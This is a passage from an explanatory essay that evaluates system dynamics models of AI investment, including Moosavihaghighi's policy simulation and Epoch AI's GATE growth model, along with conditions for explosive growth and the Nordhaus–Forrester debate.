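Moosavihaghighi compares the simulation with data for 2000 to 2024 and then runs it to 2035. The paper has three scenarios besides the baseline, and the first has two versions. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all), and the paper puts it at 0.447 in 2024.

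| Scenario | AI investment in 2035 | Unemployment in 2035 | Gini in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with no new policies | $152 billion | 5.2% | 0.49 |
| 1-A: US firms invest more to compete with DeepSeek | over $200 billion | 6.5% | 0.52 |
| 1-B: US firms adopt DeepSeek's models | $140 billion | 4.8% | 0.46 |
| 2: AI tax, retraining and slower automation | $152 billion | 4.5% | 0.44 |
| 3: AI tax, a payment to displaced workers, and one new human job for every five that AI automates | $152 billion | 4.3% | 0.42 |

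Moosavihaghighi recommends the third scenario as the best policy.

### Consistent units

Both sides of an equation must have the same units. In the one-stock model of AI capital, K is in dollars and the rates v and d are per year, so every term is in dollars per year. If a modeller subtracted the number of users from one side, the units would no longer match. This test catches misplaced and missing terms before anyone runs a simulation. A modeller could make a faulty equation pass by inventing a parameter with the units needed, so Forrester and Senge also require every parameter to stand for something real.

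The test is much weaker when variables have no units. Every variable in the AI Safety Camp model runs from zero to one, so a modeller could add public grievance to AI capability and still pass the test. The test also cannot detect a mix-up between two quantities with the same unit, such as the two "per year" rates in RAND's calculation of self-reinforcing technology.

Moosavihaghighi's equations are unpublished, so readers can't check their units. In the parameter list, public dissatisfaction triggers stronger reforms when it passes 10, and the second scenario raises this threshold to 12. The paper doesn't define a unit of dissatisfaction, so readers can't tell how dissatisfied the public is at 10 or whether 12 is plausible.

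### Extreme conditions

Modellers often know what should happen in an extreme case even when they are unsure about normal ones. An AI company with no chips should have no computing power to sell, and unemployment should never exceed 100%. A modeller can check that a model obeys such rules by setting its inputs to zero or to very large values. The DNV formula that lets firms build 200% of their planned data centres fails this kind of test, although it works well when power or chips are scarce. Vensim, the software that Moosavihaghighi used, can check a list of these rules automatically.

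Moosavihaghighi's extreme-condition test only doubles or halves inputs, such as market concentration and the skill gap. These are small changes for a model in which AI investment rises 27-fold between 2000 and 2024. A harder test would cut AI investment to zero in 2025 and check whether automation slows, then multiply investment by 100 and check whether the Gini coefficient stays below 1.

Oddly, even in the mild test, the paper reports more job displacement both when the skill gap doubles and when it halves. Perhaps displacement grows over time in both runs, but a modeller should find out why opposite changes gave the same result before trusting the equations.

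### Switching off one loop at a time

A modeller can find out what a loop does by setting one of its links to zero and running the simulation again. If the result barely changes, the loop doesn't explain it. In the model of a chip firm with lenders, removing the limit on debt makes the crash disappear, so the limit is essential to the explanation. Forrester and Senge call this a behaviour anomaly test, because removing a necessary assumption should make the model behave strangely.

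Mass and Senge argue in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables* that it is better to choose variables by their effect on the whole model's behavior than by testing each equation statistically. A statistical test of one equation mainly shows whether the available data are good enough to measure an effect. A variable that matters greatly to the model's behavior can fail the test because the data are noisy.

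Moosavihaghighi's paper doesn't report switching off any loops, although that test is badly needed here. Four of the model's six reinforcing loops raise AI investment, which grows in the model by about 15% a year on average between 2000 and 2024. The curve could look the same whether all four loops contribute equally or one produces nearly all the growth.

The policy advice depends on why firms invest in AI. Strict competition law would slow investment if market dominance drives it, but would have much less effect if firms are investing to save on wages. Running the model four times, with a different loop switched off each time, would show which loop matters in the simulation, but finding out which matters in the real economy would take evidence on firms' reasons for investing.

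### Reproducing past data

Moosavihaghighi reports root-mean-square percentage errors of 2.14% for AI investment, 1.42% for wealth, 2.83% for unemployment and 0.22% for inequality. To calculate each figure, the modeller expresses each year's error as a percentage of the true value, squares it, averages the squares over all years and takes the square root. Moosavihaghighi calls the investment result a "highly reliable forecast", but the error measures only how well the simulation matches the past.

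Sterman considers historical fit a necessary but weak test of a model. He quotes the economist Henry Phelps Brown, who warned that it is "fatally easy to get a good fit" with many different equations. It is especially easy when the data rise smoothly. An S-shaped curve that starts near zero can be described by its starting value, early growth rate and final level, so data that follow such a curve can determine only about three parameters. Moosavihaghighi lists 12 parameters that the second scenario changes, and many combinations of them could produce the same curve.

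Turning points are much more informative than a long rise. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investment in AI worldwide fell from $145 billion in 2021 to $104 billion in 2023, then rose to $151 billion in 2024. Most of the feedback loops that could explain the long rise in investment would not produce this fall. A model that reproduced the fall without having its timing supplied as an input would have passed a serious test.

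The close fit for unemployment is suspicious for the same reason. US unemployment averaged 9.6% in 2010, after the financial crisis, and jumped from 3.7% in 2019 to 8.1% in 2020 because of the pandemic. None of the model's 11 loops includes a financial crisis or a pandemic, so it could match those years to within about 3% only if outside data guided it or Moosavihaghighi smoothed the series first. Either would be legitimate, but the fit would then be little evidence that the loops are correct.

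A large error can also be harmless. Sterman therefore recommends splitting the average squared error into three parts, using a method from the economist Henri Theil:

mean squared error = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × (1 − r) × (product of the standard deviations)

Here r is the correlation between the simulated and real data. The first part is large if the simulation is consistently too high or too low, the second if it varies too much or too little, and the third if its ups and downs come at the wrong times.

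In Sterman's own model of energy and the US economy, the error for private investment was 11.7%, far above any in Moosavihaghighi's table. But almost 90% of the squared error came from the third part of Theil's breakdown, because actual investment rose and fell with the business cycle around the simulated trend. Sterman had left out the business cycle on purpose because he was studying long-term growth. The error for energy prices was 14%, and 58% of its square came from the first part, because the model missed much of the fall in prices before 1970. This suggested that something was missing from the equations. Moosavihaghighi gives only one overall Theil statistic for each variable, without this breakdown.

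### Predicting data not used in fitting

Prediction is a stronger test, since nobody can adjust parameters to match data they haven't seen. Modellers often set up this test by fitting a model to the first part of a series and predicting the rest. Moosavihaghighi's data end in 2024, so we can now test the model against later data.

The model has AI investment rising from $104 billion in 2024 to $152 billion in 2035, or about 3.5% a year. To check this, an analyst needs the same measure for later years. Stanford HAI counts venture capital and similar funding for AI companies, and its US figure for 2025 is $285.9 billion, 160.2% more than in 2024. That implies about $110 billion for 2024, close to Moosavihaghighi's figure, so the two series are comparable. (The big technology companies' capital spending is a different and larger measure.)

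| Year | Forecast, at steady growth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $104 billion (starting value) | about $110 billion |
| 2025 | $108 billion | $286 billion |
| 2026 | $111 billion | about $427 billion by the end of September, on a different count |
| 2035 | $152 billion | – |

US investment in 2025 was already 88% above the forecast for 2035. It also passed the $200 billion that Moosavihaghighi gives for an aggressive response to DeepSeek, and it grew 2.6-fold in one year, more than the doubling in the extreme-condition test.

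For 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion in US venture deals. This figure comes from a different database from Stanford's, so combining the two would not give a valid growth rate from 2025 to 2026. The gap between the forecast and the outcome is far too large for the difference in definitions to explain.

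Moosavihaghighi could object that a few enormous deals distort these totals. Our World in Data warns in *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) that such deals can make funding swing widely from year to year, and Dina shows how concentrated the market has become in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (2026). Huxiu reports in *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) that five deals made up 73% of the $267 billion raised in the first quarter. One of them, OpenAI's $122 billion round, was bigger than the model's forecast for the whole country in 2026. No system dynamics model could be expected to predict a single deal, but removing all five still leaves at least $232 billion of AI funding for the first nine months of 2026, about one and a half times the forecast for 2035.

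Forrester thought exact predictions of social systems were impossible beyond a short period, and that models should predict patterns instead. The forecast fails by that standard too, because it shows growth slowing sharply just when actual growth accelerated. Investment could still be $152 billion in 2035 if it fell by 47% from its 2025 level, but that would be a boom and bust, while the simulated curve rises smoothly.

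The model's boundary probably explains much of the failure. Its loops describe firms such as Amazon investing their own profits and savings in AI, but Stanford's series counts money that investors put into private companies, many of which spend far more than they earn. This funding depends on what investors expect AI to earn later, and none of the 11 loops includes their expectations. Extending the 15% average growth of 2000 to 2024 would have given $119 billion for 2025, which is also much too low but slightly closer than the model's forecast.

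### Varying the parameters

Sensitivity analysis means running a model with a range of parameter values to see how the results change. Zagonel and Corbet distinguish changes in the numbers, in the pattern of behaviour and in the recommended policy. In the one-stock model of AI capital, raising investment per dollar of revenue from 1 to 2 changes only the numbers, while lowering it to 0.25 changes the pattern from growth to decline. Changes in the numbers are acceptable if a model is meant to explain a pattern, but if it is meant to choose a policy, the same policy has to come out best across the plausible range of parameter values.

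Zagonel and Corbet mention a study by Wakeland and Hoarfrost that found sensitivity analysis revealed little for the effort it took, compared with checking units, structure and boundaries. That study's measures were partly subjective, and its result may not apply to models of AI, whose behaviour often depends on which side of a threshold a parameter falls. In RAND's simulation, the range chosen for one parameter largely determined the outcome.

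Moosavihaghighi ran sensitivity tests but left the results out of the paper, offering them on request. The results matter because the policies differ so little that a modest change in one parameter might reverse their ranking. Projected unemployment in 2035 is 4.5% in the second scenario and 4.3% in the third. The model's 2.83% error on past unemployment is equivalent to 0.13 percentage points at that level, and errors eleven years ahead are usually much larger than errors on past data.

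### Checking the arithmetic

Some faults can be found without the equations or the software. Moosavihaghighi writes that AI investment grew 105% a year, from $3.8 billion in 2000 to $104 billion in 2024. The correct rate is about 15%, since 3.8 × 1.148²⁴ is about 104. At 105% a year, investment would have reached $115 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's annual output. The mistake may come from dividing the total increase, about 2,640%, by 25 years, which ignores compounding.

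The results for 2035 also conflict. One table gives a Gini coefficient of 0.37 for the third scenario, and the conclusion gives 0.42. This discrepancy of 0.05 is larger than the 0.02 gap between the second and third scenarios, which the paper uses to rank the policies. The same table gives baseline investment growth as 150%, but a rise from $104 billion to $152 billion is 46%.

According to the text, investment in the second scenario grows by about 10% from 2025 to 2035, which would bring it to roughly $119 billion. The summary table gives $152 billion, the same as with no policy. The AI tax in this scenario is 3% in one place and 1.5% in another.

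These could all be mistakes in writing up a sound simulation. But without the equations, a reader can't tell which numbers the simulation produced.

### The charge of false precision

A projected unemployment rate of 4.3% in 2035 is open to the common objection that exact numbers make guesses look like knowledge. The projection has no range, and which policy looks best depends on the difference between 4.3% and 4.5%.

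The AI Safety Camp team replies that a modeller can choose a specific value, such as 0.6 for public grievance, without claiming to be sure of it. It describes its model as a map of one part of a much larger subject, not a summary of everything known about AI governance. The team invites people who disagree with a result to find and change the assumption behind it.

The distinction is sound, but the defence needs sensitivity analysis to work. A single curve shows what the modeller assumed but not how sure the modeller is. A spread of curves from many plausible assumptions would show both. The team postponed this analysis because it lacked time and suitable tools. It accepts that a result that depends on exact parameter settings would suggest a modelling error, but until someone does the analysis, nobody knows which of its results depend on them. Users who change the settings by hand are unlikely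 to find the combinations that matter most.

### A checklist for judging a model

Morecroft (2025), in *Reflections on System Dynamics in 2025*, thinks that experienced modellers can recognise expert work by its readable equations, its careful explanations of each simulation and its realistic decision rules. Readers without that experience can ask:

1. Can you get the equations, units, starting values and parameters?
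2. Do the numbers in the text and tables agree? Recalculate at least one growth rate.
3. Do the loops contain whatever pays for growth and whatever could stop it?
4. Do people in the model act only on information they would have had at the time?
5. Are the results still possible when an input is zero or a hundred times larger?
6. Which loop produces the main result, and what happens without it?
7. Do the past data include a turning point, and does the model reproduce it without outside help?
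8. How well did the model predict data that the modeller had not seen, using the same measure?
9. Does the main conclusion survive when several uncertain parameters change at once?

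## Choosing between a feedback model and an economic growth simulator

An economic growth simulator can show how much investors ought to invest, because it searches for the best plan, whereas a feedback model can only show what happens if they follow a certain rule. Epoch AI built a simulator of this kind for AI, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. *GATE* (2025) sets out its equations, and anyone can change the assumptions in an online version.

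### How GATE works

GATE models a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI take over more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output pays for more investment.

The stock of computing power follows almost the same equation as the chip firm's stock. New chips add to it, and 30% of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Separate research spending makes chips and software more efficient, with diminishing returns and an upper limit for each. Better chip designs improve only new purchases, while better software makes every existing chip more productive at once. Effective compute is the stock multiplied by software efficiency.

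The model's planner, described below, divides effective compute between training AI and running it. The size of the largest training run determines what share of tasks in the economy AI can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation starts at 10²⁸ calculations and is complete at 10³⁶. Each tenfold increase then automates another eighth of the tasks that were left at the start. Running AI for longer on a task can partly replace training. In an example from the paper, using up to 100 times as much computing power on a task extends what AI can do as much as a tenfold larger training run.

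GATE uses the compute left over from training to run "digital workers", which do the automated tasks. Its production function treats tasks as complements, so a shortage of one task limits the value of having plenty of the others. The table shows how tight this limit is at GATE's default setting, even with unlimited digital workers. It compares the economy's total labour input with that of an economy without AI.

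| Share of tasks automated | Workers move to the remaining tasks | Workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 30% | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 50% | 5.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 90% | 345-fold | 35-fold |

Most of the gain comes near the end, when people can concentrate on the few tasks that AI still can't do. But a 2.5-fold rise within a few years would already be extraordinary. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. They had expected the bottlenecks to hold growth back more. They also consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to come true.

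### How the planner chooses investment

In GATE, an imaginary planner controls the world economy in place of companies and investors. The planner chooses how much output people consume and how much goes into chips, research and ordinary capital, to maximize the total value of consumption over all future years, with less weight on later years. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task, so it invests heavily long before AI earns anything.

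The main brake on this investment is an adjustment cost, which makes rapid expansion expensive:

cost multiple = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g)

Here g is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, and a and χ determine how steeply costs rise. The paper considers values of χ above 2. If a is 1 and χ is 3 (chosen for illustration), adding 50% to the stock costs 1.6 times the normal price per unit of compute, adding 100% costs 2.3 times, and adding 300% costs seven times.

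Such high costs arise partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. GATE represents this delay only as an expense, and whatever the planner buys starts working immediately. The model therefore has no half-finished data centres or capacity that opens after demand has fallen.

With these assumptions, the best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare it with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners committed to their Stargate data centres. Goldman Sachs projects just over $1 trillion of AI spending worldwide in 2026, about a twenty-fifth of what the planner would have spent in 2025.

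The world pays workers roughly $50 trillion a year for work that AI could do under full automation. The planner therefore reasons that bringing full automation forward by even one year could be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

Two optional settings make the planner more cautious. The first makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, because real companies can't capture all the value of their discoveries. When Potlogea and Ho set this underestimate at a factor of ten, initial investment barely changed. They then added the second setting, a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, and investment fell from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far above real spending.

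Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They list other possible explanations, including expected taxes and regulation, the unknown cost of robots, and errors in the model that investors can see. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, also titled *GATE* (2025), calls the default run's immediate jump in spending unrealistic and advises against treating the results as precise predictions.

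The gap is weak evidence that real investors are making a mistake. The planner counts the benefits of automation to everyone, while a company that spent $25 trillion would have to borrow it and would lose much of the benefit to competitors and customers. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub notes that GATE's paper does not offer the planner's solution as a proxy for what markets would do. The planner also ignores the harms of AI, and including them could make the best investment much smaller.

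### When research speeds itself up

GATE's planner decides how much to spend on AI research, but AI can also make each researcher more productive. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for when this would make progress accelerate without more human researchers or computing power:

direct effect of algorithms on discovery + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

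Each effect is an elasticity. The direct effect is the percentage rise in the rate of discovery when the stock of algorithms improves by 1%, without extra help from AI. It is usually below one because the easiest discoveries come first. The product in brackets is the strength of the research loop.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4. If the research loop adds 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows but never stops. If the loop adds 0.7, the total is 1.1 and each percentage gain comes sooner than the last. If algorithmic efficiency initially triples each year, the formula then reaches infinity after about nine years, which economists call a singularity. Physical limits would take effect before then, but growth could still be extremely fast for a time.

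To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that must multiply to more than one:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both seem to have tripled each year, so it is about 1.
- The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5, when capability is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index.
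- The effect of capability on research effort therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.15. This is the source of the threshold of 15% more research productivity per index point.

Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives their estimate of 9% per point. The product of the three factors is 0.56.

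This estimate could easily be too low or too high. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the product would be 1.13, above the threshold. But the engineers probably overestimated their speed-up, and engineering is only part of research. Nobody yet knows which side of the threshold AI companies are on, and a model that fixes the loop's strength at one value will hide this uncertainty.

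### Adding the money

Progress can also accelerate because revenue from AI pays for more compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological loop, in which discoveries in one field make research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

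According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive growth requires each dollar the economy spends on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output. Trammell and Korinek review several kinds of growth model and find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could build more machines, but that automating research alone might not.

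Cunningham and colleagues use Davidson and colleagues' method to extend their own condition:

research loop + money for training compute and data + money for experiments and AI researchers > 1

The research loop here is the product of the three factors, 0.56. To estimate how much the money might add, suppose that 1% more effective compute in training raises an AI company's revenue by e%, that two thirds of research spending goes to computing, and that extra data has no effect. The two money terms are e and 0.67 × e, so the total exceeds one if e is above about 0.26.

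AI laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the effective compute in their largest training runs has grown roughly 13-fold. Comparing the two growth rates gives a crude estimate of 0.42 for e, which puts the total at about 1.3. But this attributes all revenue growth to better AI, including growth that came from sales staff, publicity and extra chips for serving customers. The true figure is probably lower, and it could easily be below 0.26. Still, a research loop too weak to accelerate by itself might do so with help from revenue.

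The extended condition also requires spending on compute and data to keep pace with revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that the economic loops take longer than the research loop and leave a full estimate to later work.

### Where the two kinds of model differ

Both kinds of model have feedback, so it does not distinguish them. Epoch AI's documentation describes an automation feedback loop as the core of GATE, and several of GATE's equations are ordinary stock-and-flow equations. The table shows how a typical system dynamics model differs from GATE.

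| | System dynamics model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A rule based on revenue, delivery times or recent growth | The best plan for all future years |
| Information | What people can see now, often late | How much compute automation takes, or the odds |
| Building time | A delay | A higher cost for expanding quickly |
| Shortage and excess | Queues, rationing and idle capacity | The planner puts all compute to its best use |
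| Equations | Any relation the modeller can defend | Production functions |
| Limit on spending | None unless the modeller adds one | World output |
| Politics | Can respond to events in the model | Taxes and caps set by the user |

Growth simulators have the advantage of limiting spending. In the one-stock model with real figures, capital grew by 44% a year. If the four big technology companies increased their planned 2026 spending at that rate, it would exceed today's entire world output in about 14 years. Nothing in the one-stock model would prevent this. In GATE, consumption and investment together cannot exceed output, so the planner would have to stop increasing AI's share much earlier.

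Production functions similarly require the modeller to state how far one input can replace another. They also prevent a doubling of every input from accidentally producing an implausible tenfold rise in output. But they can make a model rigid. GATE uses a single, constant number for how well tasks substitute for one another throughout the transition to full automation. It also ranks all tasks on one scale of difficulty, although AI has so far made slower progress with physical work than with office work.

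Political responses are the weakest part of GATE for anyone interested in the next few years. A user can cap the size of training runs or tax chips, and the planner will adjust, but the rule itself stays fixed even if automation puts millions of people out of work. Real projects already face political responses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. A system dynamics model can include the feedback from AI's effects to political responses.

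RAND's study of two competing blocs doesn't fit neatly into either category, because Sytsma combines a production function with fixed savings rates instead of an optimising planner. His comparison of fast and slow capital markets shows when the choice of investment rule matters less. If hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap between the blocs but cannot change whether their technology gap grows, because ordinary capital doesn't affect technology in the model. The capital gap approaches its target at a rate equal to depreciation times labour's share of income. With depreciation of 5% a year and a labour share of 70%, half of the adjustment takes about 20 years. A modeller can therefore ignore this delay when studying only whether the technology lead lasts, but must account for it to estimate when incomes diverge.

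### If outside finance for compute halves

The difference between decision rules and planning is clearest when both kinds of model simulate the same event. Suppose outside investors halve their funding for computing power for one year, then return to their usual behaviour.

In the one-stock model, the firm starts with $100 billion of capital. It earns 40 cents a year per dollar of capital and invests twice its revenue, with outsiders supplying half of the investment. Halving this outside funding lowers investment from $2 to $1.50 per dollar of revenue, and growth falls from 60% to 40%. As in the earlier example, investors react to slower growth by cutting the next year's investment per dollar of revenue. For every ten percentage points that growth falls below 60%, they cut it by 20 cents if their reaction is mild or 30 cents if it is strong.

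| Year | No cut in finance | Mild reaction | Strong reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160 billion | $140 billion | $140 billion |
| 3 | $410 billion | $297 billion | $250 billion |
| 5 | $1,049 billion | $675 billion | $371 billion |
| 8 | $4,295 billion | $2,496 billion | $363 billion |

With the mild reaction, growth is back to 56% by the eighth year, but the firm remains smaller than it would have been without the bad year. With the strong reaction, a single bad year ends the boom, with growth almost stopping in the seventh year and the firm shrinking in the eighth.

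GATE has no outside investors who could withdraw their money, because its planner controls all of the world's output. To simulate a withdrawal, a user has to limit spending on compute directly, and even then the effect is smaller than in the one-stock model. Suppose the planner would otherwise double the stock of compute in a year, with a at 1 and χ at 3 as before. If its spending is halved, the stock still grows by 65%, because the planner gives up the most expensive part of the expansion.

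The models differ even more in how they recover when the limit ends. The planner has less compute than intended, so each extra chip is worth more, which gives the planner a reason to invest and catch up. The investors in the one-stock model see slow growth and conclude that AI is a worse investment than they thought, so they are less inclined to invest.

This assumption explains most of the difference between the models' recoveries. If the investors in the one-stock model ignored last year's growth, they would go back to investing $2 per dollar of revenue in the second year. Growth would return to 60% immediately, and the firm would stay only 12.5% smaller than it would have been. Switching on GATE's uncertainty setting would not produce a bust, because the planner would then learn about AI's prospects only by seeing how many tasks AI can do after larger training runs. A bad year for finance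 would not lower the planner's expectations.

For a question about the next few years, the investors in the one-stock model are more realistic than GATE's planner. OpenAI had difficulty completing a funding round in late 2026 while its revenue was flat, which matches how the model's investors behave. Large companies that can pay for chips with money from their older businesses may behave more like the planner.

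RAND's model would show no change if both blocs lost the same share of their finance, because it tracks only the gaps between them.

### The dispute over *World Dynamics*

Economists and system dynamicists argued bitterly about such choices in the 1970s. Forrester's *World Dynamics* (1971) simulated the world's population, capital, farming, natural resources and pollution, and growth ended in decline. The economist William Nordhaus criticised it in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973).

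Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not estimated the model's relations from data. He also thought the model left out the main ways societies adapt. When a resource becomes scarce, its price normally rises, so people use less of it and firms look for substitutes. Technology also improves. Nordhaus found that adding technological progress and substitution could turn the model's projected decline into continued growth.

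Nordhaus argued, for example, that Forrester's population equations conflict with data from real countries, in which richer populations have fewer children. In the equations, more food per person raises the birth rate if everything else stays the same, while a higher material standard of living lowers it.

Forrester, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied in *The Debate on World Dynamics* (1974) that Nordhaus had compared a single link in the model with data that reflect many influences. Rich countries have more food than poor ones, but they also differ in material living standards, crowding and other conditions that affect births. When these conditions change together in the model, as they do in reality, the overall relation between living standards and births is consistent with the data.

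This was a good answer to the example, and it also applies to AI. Suppose a model assumes that higher prices reduce use of an AI service. Data showing that the most expensive services have the most users would not refute that assumption, because those services may also be the most capable. The modeller has to compare the data with the behaviour of the whole model, in which price and capability vary together.

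The reply doesn't fully answer the objection about data, because a model can reproduce a broad pattern even if several of its links are wrong in ways that cancel out. Many models of AI development, including growth simulators, have the same weakness. Nobody has data on how much compute full automation would take, and GATE's paper describes this number, the adjustment costs and the gap between private and social returns to research as highly uncertain. A production function doesn't supply the missing measurements, even though it looks more rigorous than a hand-drawn curve.

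Nordhaus's point about adaptation also applies to the one-stock model. The firm can buy any number of chips at the same price, so a shortage never raises the price or rewards anyone for using fewer. Anyone who finds a limit to growth in a feedback model should check whether the people in the model can realistically respond to it.

A model can respond to scarcity without prices. *World Dynamics* had no prices, but it moved investment into farming when food ran short. GATE has no explicit prices either, but its planner values scarce things more highly. Leaving out prices makes GATE harder to test. The GATE paper notes that a version with wages and interest rates could be compared with real markets, where prices already reflect what people expect.

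Nordhaus later built DICE, a well-known model of climate change and the economy that has an optimising planner much like GATE's. He had criticised Forrester's *World Dynamics* because the people in it adapted too little. Models like DICE and GATE can be criticised for the opposite reason, because a planner with perfect foresight adapts too well. Real adaptation to AI will fall somewhere between the two, and how fast it happens is an empirical question.

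### Matching the model to the question

A system dynamics model is the better choice for questions about timing and mistakes, such as whether data centres will open after demand has fallen, whether a funding slump will spread, or whether a law will arrive before the harm it is meant to prevent. These depend on people acting late or on poor information. GATE assumes a planner who knows the future and doesn't make such mistakes, so it would miss these problems however good its data were.

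Growth simulators suit questions about what is worth doing over decades. They can estimate how much a research subsidy would raise output, whether the world could afford a given build-out, and how far unautomated tasks would hold back growth. A feedback model has no measure of which outcome is best unless the modeller adds one. GATE has no labour market, so a modeller studying wages needs a growth model that includes one. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are and on whether doubling all inputs doubles output.

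Some questions need both models. A government considering a tax on AI chips might want to know how much the tax would cost the economy in the long run and whether it could set off a crash next year. The modellers should start both models with the same stock of chips and level of spending, and apply the same tax. They should also limit total spending in the feedback model, as a growth simulator already does.

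If the models give different answers, the modellers can swap one assumption at a time between them, as with the investors who ignored last year's growth. In GATE, the planner could respond to the tax by moving money from chips to software research. In the one-stock model, the tax would slow growth, and investors who react strongly to slower growth would then withdraw. The tax would reduce the amount of compute in both models, but the reduction would be modest in GATE and the start of a bust in the one-stock model. The government would need evidence on how investors react to slower growth before relying on either answer.
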